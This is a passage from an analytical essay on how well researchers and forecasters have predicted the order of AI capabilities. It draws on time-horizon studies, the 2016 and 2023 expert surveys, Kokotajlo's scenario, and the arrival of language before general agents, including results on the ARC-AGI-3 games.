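By these estimates, a programming task that took a person two hours was about as hard for AI as a computer-use task that took a person one to three minutes. One computer-use benchmark's designers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. People click on the right button without thinking, so the time they take doesn't reflect how hard this is for a model.

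Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long, and still answered 67% correctly when the videos lasted between half an hour and an hour. Kwa and Cheng suspect that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video. Video length is also a poor measure of human effort, since a viewer can skip to the part that matters. Even in programming, some measures of human difficulty fail to predict AI performance, as the price of a freelance coding job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it.

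*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, questions whether hours can measure every kind of difficulty. Digging a canal across Mexico with a shovel, factoring an enormous number, persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine and discovering the laws of electromagnetism are hard in such different ways that comparing them by how long they would take a human may mean very little. METR itself expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

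Human and machine difficulty can rise together within every field but seem to move in opposite directions when fields are combined. In an invented example that uses METR's slope of 0.6, an agent succeeds at 40% of one-minute errands on a website and 17% of four-minute ones, and at 80% of one-hour programming tasks and 55% of four-hour ones. Longer tasks are harder for the agent in both fields. But across both fields, it does better at the tasks that take people hours than at those that take minutes, which looks like Moravec's paradox.

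Selection also affects these comparisons. Kwa and Cheng point out that researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect quick progress. Kwa and Cheng also had almost no data on fields where AI's horizons were short, and none on the main skills of management or nursing, two of the most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

### Tasks from real jobs

A list of what people do at work is a better source of a fair sample, because the tasks matter whether or not AI can do them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupational tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models examples of more than 6,000 of these tasks and collected over 60,000 ratings from people with experience of the job. The raters judged whether a manager would accept the work without changes, and estimated how long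 a person would take.

Overall, the models' work was acceptable 60% of the time. Longer tasks were only slightly harder for them. When tasks took people ten times as long, the success rate fell by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to a little over 53%. With METR's slope, the same increase in length would lower it from 60% to about 17%.

In about half of the job families, the models did significantly worse on longer tasks. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of length from zero.

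There are at least two possible explanations for the difference from METR's results. One is that an early mistake in a long programming task often ruins everything after it, whereas many long office tasks may consist of independent parts. Ten product descriptions take ten times as long to write as one, but a mistake in the first doesn't affect the others. The other explanation is that the raters estimated the times, while METR mostly measured them. Errors in those estimates would make the link look weaker than it is.

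Even this sample was filtered, because Mertens and colleagues first had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time. This removed purely physical work, and presumably much else that AI could not do, so the study cannot show how human difficulty relates to machine difficulty across all jobs. But among text-based tasks of the kind people are paid to do, it found no sign that AI does better on those that take people longer.

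A weak link between task length and success rate also makes the order less important. Models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks between 2024 and 2025, and Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task models could complete at a given success rate doubled in only 2.7 months. At that rate, models would do as well on tasks ten times as long about nine months later. A forecaster who correctly predicted the order of two office tasks could therefore gain very little warning from it.

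### Questions that people find easy

Other researchers have looked for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces an exam of 544 simple questions, in text and pictures, covering 20 basic abilities. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The exam measures whether a model gets an easy question right every time, including slight variations of it, whereas most benchmarks measure the hardest problems a model can solve. Google reports that the leading models made significant progress on the exam in the six months before its launch.

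Consistency matters when comparing models with people, because a person who can read a neon sign once can read it every time. If a model answers a question correctly on one try and fails on the next, the question is not easy for it in the same sense.

To keep the exam up to date, Google is inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Questions chosen this way cannot show how much of what people find easy is hard for AI, because the ones that models already answer correctly are excluded. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, also filters its questions to keep the test challenging for the models it evaluates, after checking that they are clear and have only one answer. Such filters make sense for people who want to improve AI, since they learn nothing from a test that every model passes. But anyone who collects the results as examples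 of what is hard for AI is repeating the mistake that Narayanan describes.

Some visual tasks were still extremely hard for AI in the summer of 2026. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting tangled loops, with five questions of each kind. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Claude Fable 5, which was very good at reasoning and coding, got only three questions right.

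### Do different models find the same tasks hard?

Even if human difficulty is a poor guide, AI systems might share an order of their own. A forecaster could then watch which capabilities the leading model gains and expect the others to gain them in the same order. If the order were strict, a better model could do everything a weaker one can.

The statistics behind the time horizon assume something close to this. In Nguyen and Fithian's fullest model, each AI system has one number for its ability, each task has one number for its difficulty, and the average chance of success depends on the gap between them. In this model, if debugging a program is harder for one system than writing it, the same is true for every other system.

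Some evidence from software supports this assumption. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's original method, which gives each AI system its own slope, with a version in which all 26 systems share one. On 11 of 12 measures, the shared slope better predicted results for tasks held back from the analysis. This suggests that AI systems' performance declines at a similar rate as tasks get longer. It does not prove a common order, partly because a simpler formula often predicts better when data are scarce. Nguyen and Fithian also assumed that one number is enough to describe a task's difficulty, so their analysis would not reveal a task that is easy for one company's models and hard for another's.

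The results in vision look less orderly. *An Exam for Active Observers* reports only weak overlap between the questions that the six models answered correctly. Weak overlap is not very surprising when scores are this low. GPT-5.5 answered nine of the 85 questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 answered three. If those correct answers had fallen at random, the two models would have shared about 0.3 correct answers on average. If the models followed a strict common order, though, GPT-5.5 would have correctly answered the three questions that Claude Fable 5 did.

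Models from the same company may tend to succeed on the same tasks. On one of the counting tasks, each of the three Claude models answered one question correctly, while GPT-5.5 and both Gemini models answered none. On another, only the two Gemini models answered a question correctly. Five questions per task are far too few to establish this pattern, but we would expect it if the order in which models acquire skills depended on each company's training data and priorities. A proper test would track a fixed and varied list of skills through several generations of models from different companies.

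### How far human difficulty is a guide

Erdil's version of the evolutionary argument also relies on comparing people with machines. He agrees with Narayanan that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly correlated with its difficulty for machines, but he rejects the idea that the two are unrelated. He thinks that brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways, and that the similarity is hard to see because natural selection made people exceptionally good at a few things. He adds that when AI cannot do a task at all, there is no trend to extrapolate, and a comparison with the brain may be the only information available.

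The measurements support Erdil within some fields and Narayanan between them. In programming and contest mathematics, a forecaster can safely expect AI to manage two-hour problems before it manages most two-day problems of the same type. The same guess is much less reliable for office work, and almost useless for questions about videos. Between fields, neither the paradox nor its opposite reliably predicts the order. Models that could do an hour of programming failed at a few minutes of clicking, as the paradox would suggest. But computers learned to recognise objects in photographs, which people do without effort, years before they could write working software, contrary to the paradox. A person might need two days to repair a large program and ten minutes to tidy a kitchen, but those times are very little help in predicting which AI will do first.

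## How well earlier forecasts got the order right

Even without a reliable rule, experts might be able to judge the order case by case. Some wrote down their guesses long enough ago that we can now check them.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked when 32 milestones, such as winning the World Series of Poker and writing a bestseller, would become feasible for AI. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to.

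Each researcher considered only four milestones, picked at random. Half of the researchers gave the number of years until AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each one. The other half gave the chance that AI would reach each one within 10, 20 and 50 years. The table shows some of the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

| Task or job | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within ten years |
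|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop employee | 5.5 | 55% |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | 50% |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 | 1% |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 35 | 5% |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals | 50 | 5% |
| Do the whole job of a truck driver | 10 | 50% |
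| Do the whole job of a surgeon | 30 | 5% |
| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 50 | 0% |

By these medians, a robot would fold laundry in about 2021, more than four years before AI could write a short program to sort a list. AI would match the best students in the Putnam, a very difficult math competition for North American undergraduates, in 2051. Machines would be able to replace surgeons 20 years before they could replace the survey's respondents.

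The answers about jobs and tasks conflict. The median forecast was 40 years for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 50 years for machines that can do AI research and 90 for machines that can do all jobs. This order is impossible, because a machine that can do every task can also do AI research. Different people answered the two sets of questions, so individual researchers were not necessarily inconsistent. Comparing the 50 years for AI researchers with the 35 for the Putnam would be a mistake, because people gave much later dates when they thought about whole jobs.

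### Levermore's scoring

Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the 32 milestones in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. With a year allowed for a laboratory to do what was already feasible, his check covered the forecasts for the first five and a half years. He judged that AI had reached 10 of the milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. They were nearly right about the overall speed of progress, and would have scored worse if all their predicted times had been 1.5 times shorter or longer.

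The verdicts were partly subjective, and Levermore thought the true number could be from 7 to 15. Levermore also counted only public achievements, so a milestone that nobody had tried to reach counted as a failure even if it was feasible. This may have affected the verdict on Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. The researchers expected AI to beat the best human players in four years, but few companies had much reason to pay for that.

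Levermore used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives something a 10% chance gets a penalty of 0.81 (0.9 squared) if it happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.21, compared with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 0.25 for one who always says 50%.

Levermore shuffled the researchers' forecasts among the milestones at random and scored them again to find out whether the researchers had known which areas would progress fastest. The shuffled forecasts scored 0.31, much worse than the original ones, which suggests that the researchers knew a good deal about the order.

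However, Levermore tried only one shuffle, and it happened to score badly. With the same scoring method, the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine scores at least as well as the researchers did. Someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met but had no idea which, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. On this measure, the researchers' opinions about which milestones would come first hardly improved their score.

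### Counting pairs

The Brier score depends on how confident forecasters are as well as on whether they have the order right. To test the order alone, we can pair each milestone that AI had reached with each one it hadn't, and check which the researchers expected first. Levermore did not do this, but the published table contains enough data to do it.

Pairing each of the 10 milestones reached with each of the 22 not reached gives 220 pairs. The researchers' median forecasts had the right order for 105 pairs, the wrong order for 57, and a tie for 58. The researchers were right about 65% of the untied pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, they correctly expected poker before the Putnam, but wrongly expected laundry before Python.

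Most of this advantage came from four milestones with medians of 20 years or more: the Putnam, the top theorems, the bestseller and translating a newly discovered language. AI had reached none of them by 2023, so they account for 40 of the 105 correct pairs. Among the other 28 milestones, the medians were in the right order for 65 pairs and the wrong order for 57, a success rate of 53%, which is hardly better than chance.

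Of the 57 wrong pairs, 54 combined one of six milestones that AI reached early with one of nine that it had not reached by 2023. The six each had a median forecast of ten years and included writing Python, transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The nine had shorter medians and included folding laundry, playing Angry Birds and playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Levermore similarly concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics.

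The researchers who gave probabilities instead of years did better. If we rank the milestones by the chance these researchers gave them of arriving within ten years, 146 pairs are in the right order, 51 are in the wrong order and 23 are tied, so 74% of the untied pairs are right. Without the four most distant milestones, the figure is 68%. Since the survey assigned the two kinds of question at random, these researchers were probably no more expert than the others. Either asking for probabilities produces better judgements, or they were lucky. Between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone, and only about half of them answered each kind of question, so a few different answers could have moved a milestone several places.

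### The same forecasts in December 2026

Since 2023, AI has reached one of the milestones that had helped the researchers most, matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition. By November 2025, a Chinese team's model could do this for almost any year's competition. The researchers had expected it to take 35 years from the survey, but it took about nine. Robots still could not fold laundry as well as a shop employee, although the researchers who gave probabilities had thought this 11 times as likely as the Putnam milestone within ten years.

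The milestone for top theorems is harder to judge. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, but people had chosen the problems, and the milestone requires AI to come up with the theorems as well. This progress surprised even people who were following AI closely. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a forecaster revisits a mid-January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer the prediction seemed clearly wrong, though on a second look the case was more ambiguous.

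Updating only the mathematics milestones would be unfair, because AI has very probably passed some easier ones too, such as writing a good school history essay. Nobody has published new verdicts on all 32 milestones, so the table shows how the count of pairs changes under different assumptions.

| What AI has reached | Right | Wrong | Tied | Share of untied pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levermore's 10 milestones | 105 | 57 | 58 | 65% |
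| Those 10 and the Putnam | 96 | 77 | 58 | 55% |
| Those 10, the Putnam and the top theorems | 85 | 97 | 58 | 47% |
| The Putnam and everything with a median of ten years or less, except laundry | 89 | 23 | 0 | 79% |

The last row favors the researchers because it assumes that AI has done nearly everything they expected by 2026, including assembling any Lego set with an ordinary robot. The true figure could be anywhere in this wide range, but we can be more certain about single pairs. For example, the researchers put the Putnam second to last of the 32 milestones and laundry among the first eight, but AI reached the Putnam milestone before laundry.

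### The 2023 survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put similar questions to 2,778 researchers in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. They asked about 39 tasks, including the original 32. In the 2025 version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues chart the tasks from earliest to latest predicted date. Simple Python code comes first, the school history essay second, laundry 24th and the Putnam 30th.

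Laundry was now much further down the list, which was an improvement. Putting Python first did little to test the researchers' foresight, because Levermore had already judged that AI could do it. The six tasks that they placed more than ten years away are a better test.

| Task | Median forecast in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 12 years |
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years |
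| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 years |
| Do the research for such a paper and write it | 19 years |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 22 years |
| Solve a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 years |

The researchers had seen two years of rapid progress in language and code, and had moved laundry down their list, but they still expected an electrician's work to be easier for AI than a mathematician's. AI solved a major mathematics problem before it could do the other tasks, or at least long before it could wire a house. Less than three years after the survey, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. Robots in 2026 still struggled with unfamiliar door handles.

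They also still expected AI to replace surgeons before AI researchers. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77) and healthcare (56). This may be because people know the difficult parts of their own work far better than those of a nurse's or an electrician's. The researchers may still be right about whole jobs, because a job can last long after AI has learned most of its tasks.

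Forecasts of timing also moved in opposite directions. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016, and the researchers they surveyed now expected 15 of the tasks to be achieved later. Yet these researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, 14 years sooner than in the 2016 forecast.

### Frey and Osborne on jobs

Three years before the first of these surveys, Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. It is best known for concluding that about 47% of US employment was at risk, but it also gave reasons why some jobs would be harder to automate than others.

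80,000 Hours' *Which careers are most likely to be automated?* (2015) listed jobs that mainly require perception and skill with objects, such as installation and repair, as having a medium risk of automation (30% to 70%). Jobs that rely on creative or social intelligence, including most jobs in management, education, healthcare, the arts and the media, had a risk below 30%. In a later reappraisal, Frey and Osborne recalled that they had also put software engineers, journalists and scientists at low risk.

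Frey and Osborne correctly predicted that manual work in unpredictable surroundings would be hard to automate, but they wrongly expected creative work to be harder still. Their 2013 figures put software engineers at lower risk of automation than plumbers. By 2026, AI could write working software and produce pictures and articles, but no robot could repair a boiler in an ordinary home.

In their defence, they were ranking whole jobs, and AI had not replaced software engineers as a profession by 2026. They also said that creative and social work would be safe only "in the absence of major leaps". That condition is sensible, but it doesn't specify where the next leap will come, which is what a forecaster of the order most needs to know. In 2023 Frey still expected the same barriers to hold without a major breakthrough, according to the Oxford Martin School, the research institute where they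 had published the original paper.

### Kokotajlo's scenario for 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) as a story of AI's next five years. He wrote it one year at a time, treating the years he had already written as true when he guessed the next one.

In the story, companies in 2022 turn models that predict text into chatbots that are fun to talk to but erratic. By 2024 some systems write notes to themselves as they work, but they drift off task and often end up producing gibberish. In 2025 developers focus more on letting models work longer before they answer than on making them bigger. In 2026 AI assistants finally become useful for serious paid work.

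This order was right, and most of the dates were close. Chatbots came first, then models that reason in writing, then agents. The result is impressive because the essay appeared more than a year before ChatGPT.

But this kind of order was easier to predict than the kind in the surveys. A model can't reason in writing until it can write coherently, and a model that can reason makes a much better agent. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo explained that he kept asking what the obvious next step would be. That method works when each step builds on the one before, but it would not have helped him decide whether AI would learn to fold shirts before it learned to prove theorems.

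Kokotajlo did less well on abilities outside this sequence. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, and expected this to lead to useful agents. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that AI first beat people at Diplomacy in late 2022. That was before the arrival of reasoning models, which he had expected to come first, although Kokotajlo believes the program did so well only because its opponents did not know it was a machine. The success also did not lead to agents, which developers trained mainly on mathematics, coding and web research instead of games.

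He also predicted that in 2023 driverless cars would still seem far off. In the interview he cited this as evidence that he had not overestimated AI's progress in the physical world. If anything, he had underestimated it, given how far Waymo's driverless taxis had spread by 2026.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of the predictions about 2022 to 2024 in Kokotajlo's scenario. Nineteen were right, nine were ambiguous or partly right, and seven were wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were fully right, compared with seven of the 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition. Many of the predictions concerned hype, propaganda or the supply of chips, so the total doesn't measure how well Kokotajlo foresaw the order of capabilities.

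People pay attention to this scenario partly because it proved accurate. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such scenarios and hoped that others would write their own. To know whether the method works, someone would have to grade the forgotten scenarios too.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters looking only a year ahead can use recent test scores as a guide. Epoch AI reviewed the predictions that 421 people made for 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares their median forecasts with the results on four benchmarks.

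| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

The forecasts were good on speed, except for Cybench. They also got the order right except for the top two benchmarks, which changed places. But the forecasters had kept all four in their existing order, so assuming no change would have worked equally well.

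The forecasters did better at predicting where AI would improve most. They correctly expected the largest gain on OSWorld and the next largest on Cybench. Their success was partly because low scores had more room to rise, but FrontierMath started as low as OSWorld, and they correctly expected it to gain much less. The scores are only a rough guide to the order of capabilities, since 80% on one benchmark may represent a very different level of skill from 80% on another.

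Forecasts of Cybench scores can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities, because forecasters have to predict which scores companies will publish as well as what their models can do. Epoch AI found that many forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers would attract unwelcome attention.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 65% for an increase in the rating for acting autonomously, 60% for computer security, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three within the year. The forecasters correctly expected models that were better at coding and using computers to become riskier in the related areas, but they underestimated how soon models could give useful help to someone with only basic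 training in biology. They thought this ability would probably come later than the others, and it arrived in the same year.

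## Whether language and code arrived before general agency

Language and code arrived before general agency. By the end of 2022 a program could converse on most subjects, and two years later programs could fix many bugs in real software. At the end of 2026, no publicly known AI system could manage long, unfamiliar projects in most fields as well as a capable person. The gap is much shorter under a less demanding definition of general agency. Some well-informed researchers had not expected language to come first.

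### Agents that learn from reward

In the late 2010s, many of the most striking advances in AI came from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some researchers expected general intelligence to come the same way. The boldest statement of this view, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), argued that an agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward in an environment as complex as the real world could develop most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. One of its examples is a robot rewarded only for keeping a kitchen clean. To do well, the robot has to recognise dirty plates, remember where the pans go, follow conversations that warn of mess to come, and persuade small children to be tidier. On this view, it would learn language without separate training, because language helps it keep the kitchen clean.

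The evidence came mainly from games. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, received a reward of 0 throughout a game of Go, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From that single number it learned openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems and struggled to combine.

If general intelligence comes this way, language should develop along with an agent's other abilities, not years ahead of them. But Silver and colleagues gave no dates. They wrote a year after GPT-3 had shown how much a model could learn by predicting text, and they acknowledged that success but doubted that prediction alone would produce the full range of language skills. A salesperson, for example, chooses words for their effect on the customer, and people fighting a new disease may need to say things that no existing text contains.

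Silver and colleagues also offered no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and for language the amount could be enormous. If an agent earns a reward only for one particular five-word request, and starts by picking words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000, it will succeed about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. Go doesn't have this problem, because one player wins even when both are unskilled, and the program learns something from the result. A model already trained on a lot of text doesn't have it either, since it can make a sensible request on the first try.

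In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) rejected the claim that maximising a single number is a suitable basis for general intelligence. They object to the form of the reward, so even if they are right, their argument doesn't show whether language or agency would come first.

### Drexler's forecast of AI services

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI would instead develop as a growing collection of services, each with a limited task, such as translation, engineering design or programming. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a general agent could. People could still build general agents, but by then other kinds of AI would already be very capable.

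Drexler's reasons were mostly practical. Extensive knowledge of history and chemistry may improve a translation program, but the ability to pursue its own long-term plans does not. Developers can test a stable product thoroughly before releasing it. They can also pool the experience of many copies, as they do with self-driving cars, instead of leaving each machine to learn alone.

The order matters to Drexler because many stories of dangerous AI have people facing a superintelligent agent with nothing comparable on their side. If the services come first, people will already have equally capable advice and security systems when such an agent appears.

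Drexler's forecast is hard to judge. He wrote that broad services "will (or readily could)" precede general agents, and the words in brackets make the forecast compatible with almost any outcome. He also meant superintelligent services, which go well beyond what AI offered in most fields in 2026. But the same argument should apply to weaker systems, and we have a record of those.

### Game-playing agents came before conversation

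If an agent is any AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, agents came well before conversation. In 2015 DeepMind published a program that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen image and the score. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. By October 2019 its AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players of StarCraft II, a game in which players manage an economy and an army at once, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing.

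These programs could plan, explore and react to setbacks, but each could do so in only one game. DeepMind used the same algorithm for Go, chess and shogi, but had to train a separate player for each. The claim that language came before agency can therefore only be about general agency.

### From fluent text to working agents

The table gives the main steps, mostly by the date when a developer published or released the system.

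| Date | System | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Write fluent paragraphs, often losing the thread |
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | Write convincing short articles |
| Summer 2021 | Codex | Write short programs from a description |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Converse on most subjects |
| Spring 2023 | AutoGPT and similar programs | Attempt almost any task on a computer, and usually fail |
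| 2024 | Coding agents | Repair some faults in real software |
| 2025 | Agents that use browsers and desktop programs | Finish many short tasks on a computer |
| 2026 | Agents based on models such as GPT-6 Astra | Do many hours' worth of programming and master unfamiliar games |

Fluent text came about a year before useful code. OpenAI created Codex by training a model further on public programs, then tested it on 164 short programming problems. Codex solved 29% on the first attempt and 70% when it had 100 attempts at each. GPT-3 could write a passable essay but solved none of the problems on the first attempt.

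AI could therefore write short programs before the first widely used chatbot appeared, although most people remember the opposite order. The release dates may be misleading, because Google had demonstrated a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021, shortly before Codex, but had not released it to the public. Writing a ten-line function also falls far short of code competence, which AI did not reach until well after ChatGPT.

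ChatGPT also required training beyond text prediction. A model trained only to predict text may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. OpenAI had people rank the model's replies, then used reinforcement learning to make the kind they preferred more likely. This helped the model hold a conversation, but it had already learned nearly all of its language from prediction.

The best evidence that language ability can exist without much general agency comes from 2023, when GPT-4 could explain a lease well but often failed when asked to pursue a goal. That spring, enthusiasts wrote programs that connected it to web searches and files and gave it goals such as researching a market or starting a business. AutoGPT, the best known of these programs, prompted the model for the next step, carried it out, and prompted it again. It often repeated finished steps, lost track of what it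 had found, or drifted into side tasks. In July, researchers at Carnegie Mellon published WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites. Their best GPT-4 agent completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

Coding agents improved sooner than agents for other work, such as operating a desktop. In October 2023, the best model in the original SWE-bench study fixed about 2% of the real software faults it was given. A year later, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 49% of a smaller set that people had checked for fairness. In April 2024, the best desktop agent completed 12% of the tasks in OSWorld, where people managed 72%. By the end of 2025, the best score was 73%.

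Drexler was right that people would have AI that could translate, summarise and write code before they had a capable general agent. But a single model turned out to provide most of these services, whereas he had expected specialised systems to have lasting advantages, with broader systems coordinating them. Developers could then turn that model into an agent, so the period with services but no agents was short. Companies have also spent heavily on building general agents, which Drexler thought offered "no compelling value". However, most agents in 2026 still worked on one bounded assignment at a time and stopped when they had finished it, and Drexler's model includes agents of that kind.

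Silver and colleagues predicted what would follow language better than they predicted how AI would acquire it. They wrote that prediction alone cannot be enough for intelligence that pursues goals, because it provides no principle for choosing actions. The agents of 2023 had that weakness, and training with rewards corrected much of it.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model only produces text, so developers write a second program, often called a harness, that turns some of the text into actions. Take the online shop that charges tax twice on returned goods. A coding agent might repair it like this:

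1. The harness gives the model the customer's complaint and a list of tools, such as searching the shop's files, editing them and running tests.
2. The model writes a request to search for "refund".
3. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text.
4. The model reads everything so far and asks to open one of the files.
5. It changes a line and asks for the tests. One fails, so it reads the error message and tries a different change.
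6. The tests pass, and the model writes a short report and stops.

This loop fits the definition of an agent that Silver and colleagues use:

Aₜ = α(Hₜ), where Hₜ = O₁, A₁, O₂, A₂, …, Oₜ

Here Oₜ is what the agent observes at step t, Aₜ is the action it takes, and Hₜ is the history of what it has seen and done so far. The function α uses that history to choose the next action. A language model can serve as α without any change to its design because the harness can write the whole history as text.

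The history soon becomes very long, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Developers therefore let the model keep notes, or have it replace the older part of the history with a summary, a process they call compaction. If the summary omits a change the agent has already tried, the agent may try it again, much as AutoGPT did.

Memory can make a surprisingly large difference to a model's performance. In July 2026 OpenAI was puzzled that its GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved old problems in mathematics, did so badly on a set of simple puzzle games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of turning on compaction and keeping the model's earlier reasoning. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

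Long tasks also require the agent to notice and repair its own mistakes. If a task takes 50 actions, and each has a 5% chance of ruining the result, the agent succeeds only about 8% of the time. If it notices and repairs four out of every five mistakes, the risk per action falls to 1% and the agent succeeds about 61% of the time. This helps to explain why GPT-4 could be useless after an hour on a task even though its single answers could be impressive.

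Ordinary text gives models little practice at recovering from mistakes, so developers also train them on whole tasks. They use the same method as for short programs, except that each attempt is a long series of searches, edits and tests, and the reward comes at the end. An attempt that recovers from a mistake partway through still earns the full reward, so the model learns to recover. AlphaZero learned similarly from the result of each game, but it did not need to train on text first.

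### Unfamiliar games in 2026

An agent may do well at familiar office tasks only because it trained on similar ones. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to rule this out. Each of its environments is a small game with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. The games use no language and require almost no knowledge of the world. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all of the environments, while leading models scored below 1%.

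The spring results shocked people who had been following AI's progress in other areas. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a blog post from those weeks, says its author had expected low scores, but not this low.

| Model | When | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | 0.18% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 0.43% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
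| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard setup is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction. Scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup, so the adapted setup accounts for only the last 37 points of the 99.9% that *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits to it. Similar settings had only tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's low score two months earlier, so Astra itself must have been much better.

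ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning its developers allowed. On the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. For these games, remembering earlier reasoning seems to have mattered more than doing a lot of new reasoning at each move.

The test's designers wrongly predicted that AI would need many more moves than people to work out a new game, even when it eventually won. They had tested about 500 members of the public to find the typical number of moves for each level. On the adapted setup, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

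ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal, none of which is true of opening a shop in another country. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a team called Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, using a system that anyone can run offline. That is slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra scored on the standard setup, though the conditions differed. If a system built for a contest can do this well, success at the games does not require an agent that can also draft a contract, just as researchers found that success at chess did not.

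### Software and paid work in late 2026

Agents were strongest at programming, but even there they fell short of a good professional. In October 2026, Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades each change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. This is a stricter standard than passing tests. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison. Benchmark designers pick problems that are hard for current models, so the figure probably understates how often maintainers would accept Fable's everyday work.

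Agents still did badly at freelance work in 2025. That October, Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety gave agents 240 projects of the kind freelancers do for pay, including architectural drawings, animation and game design. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Many of the projects took people more than a day and required drawings, sound or video, so they were much harder for a language model than writing a report.

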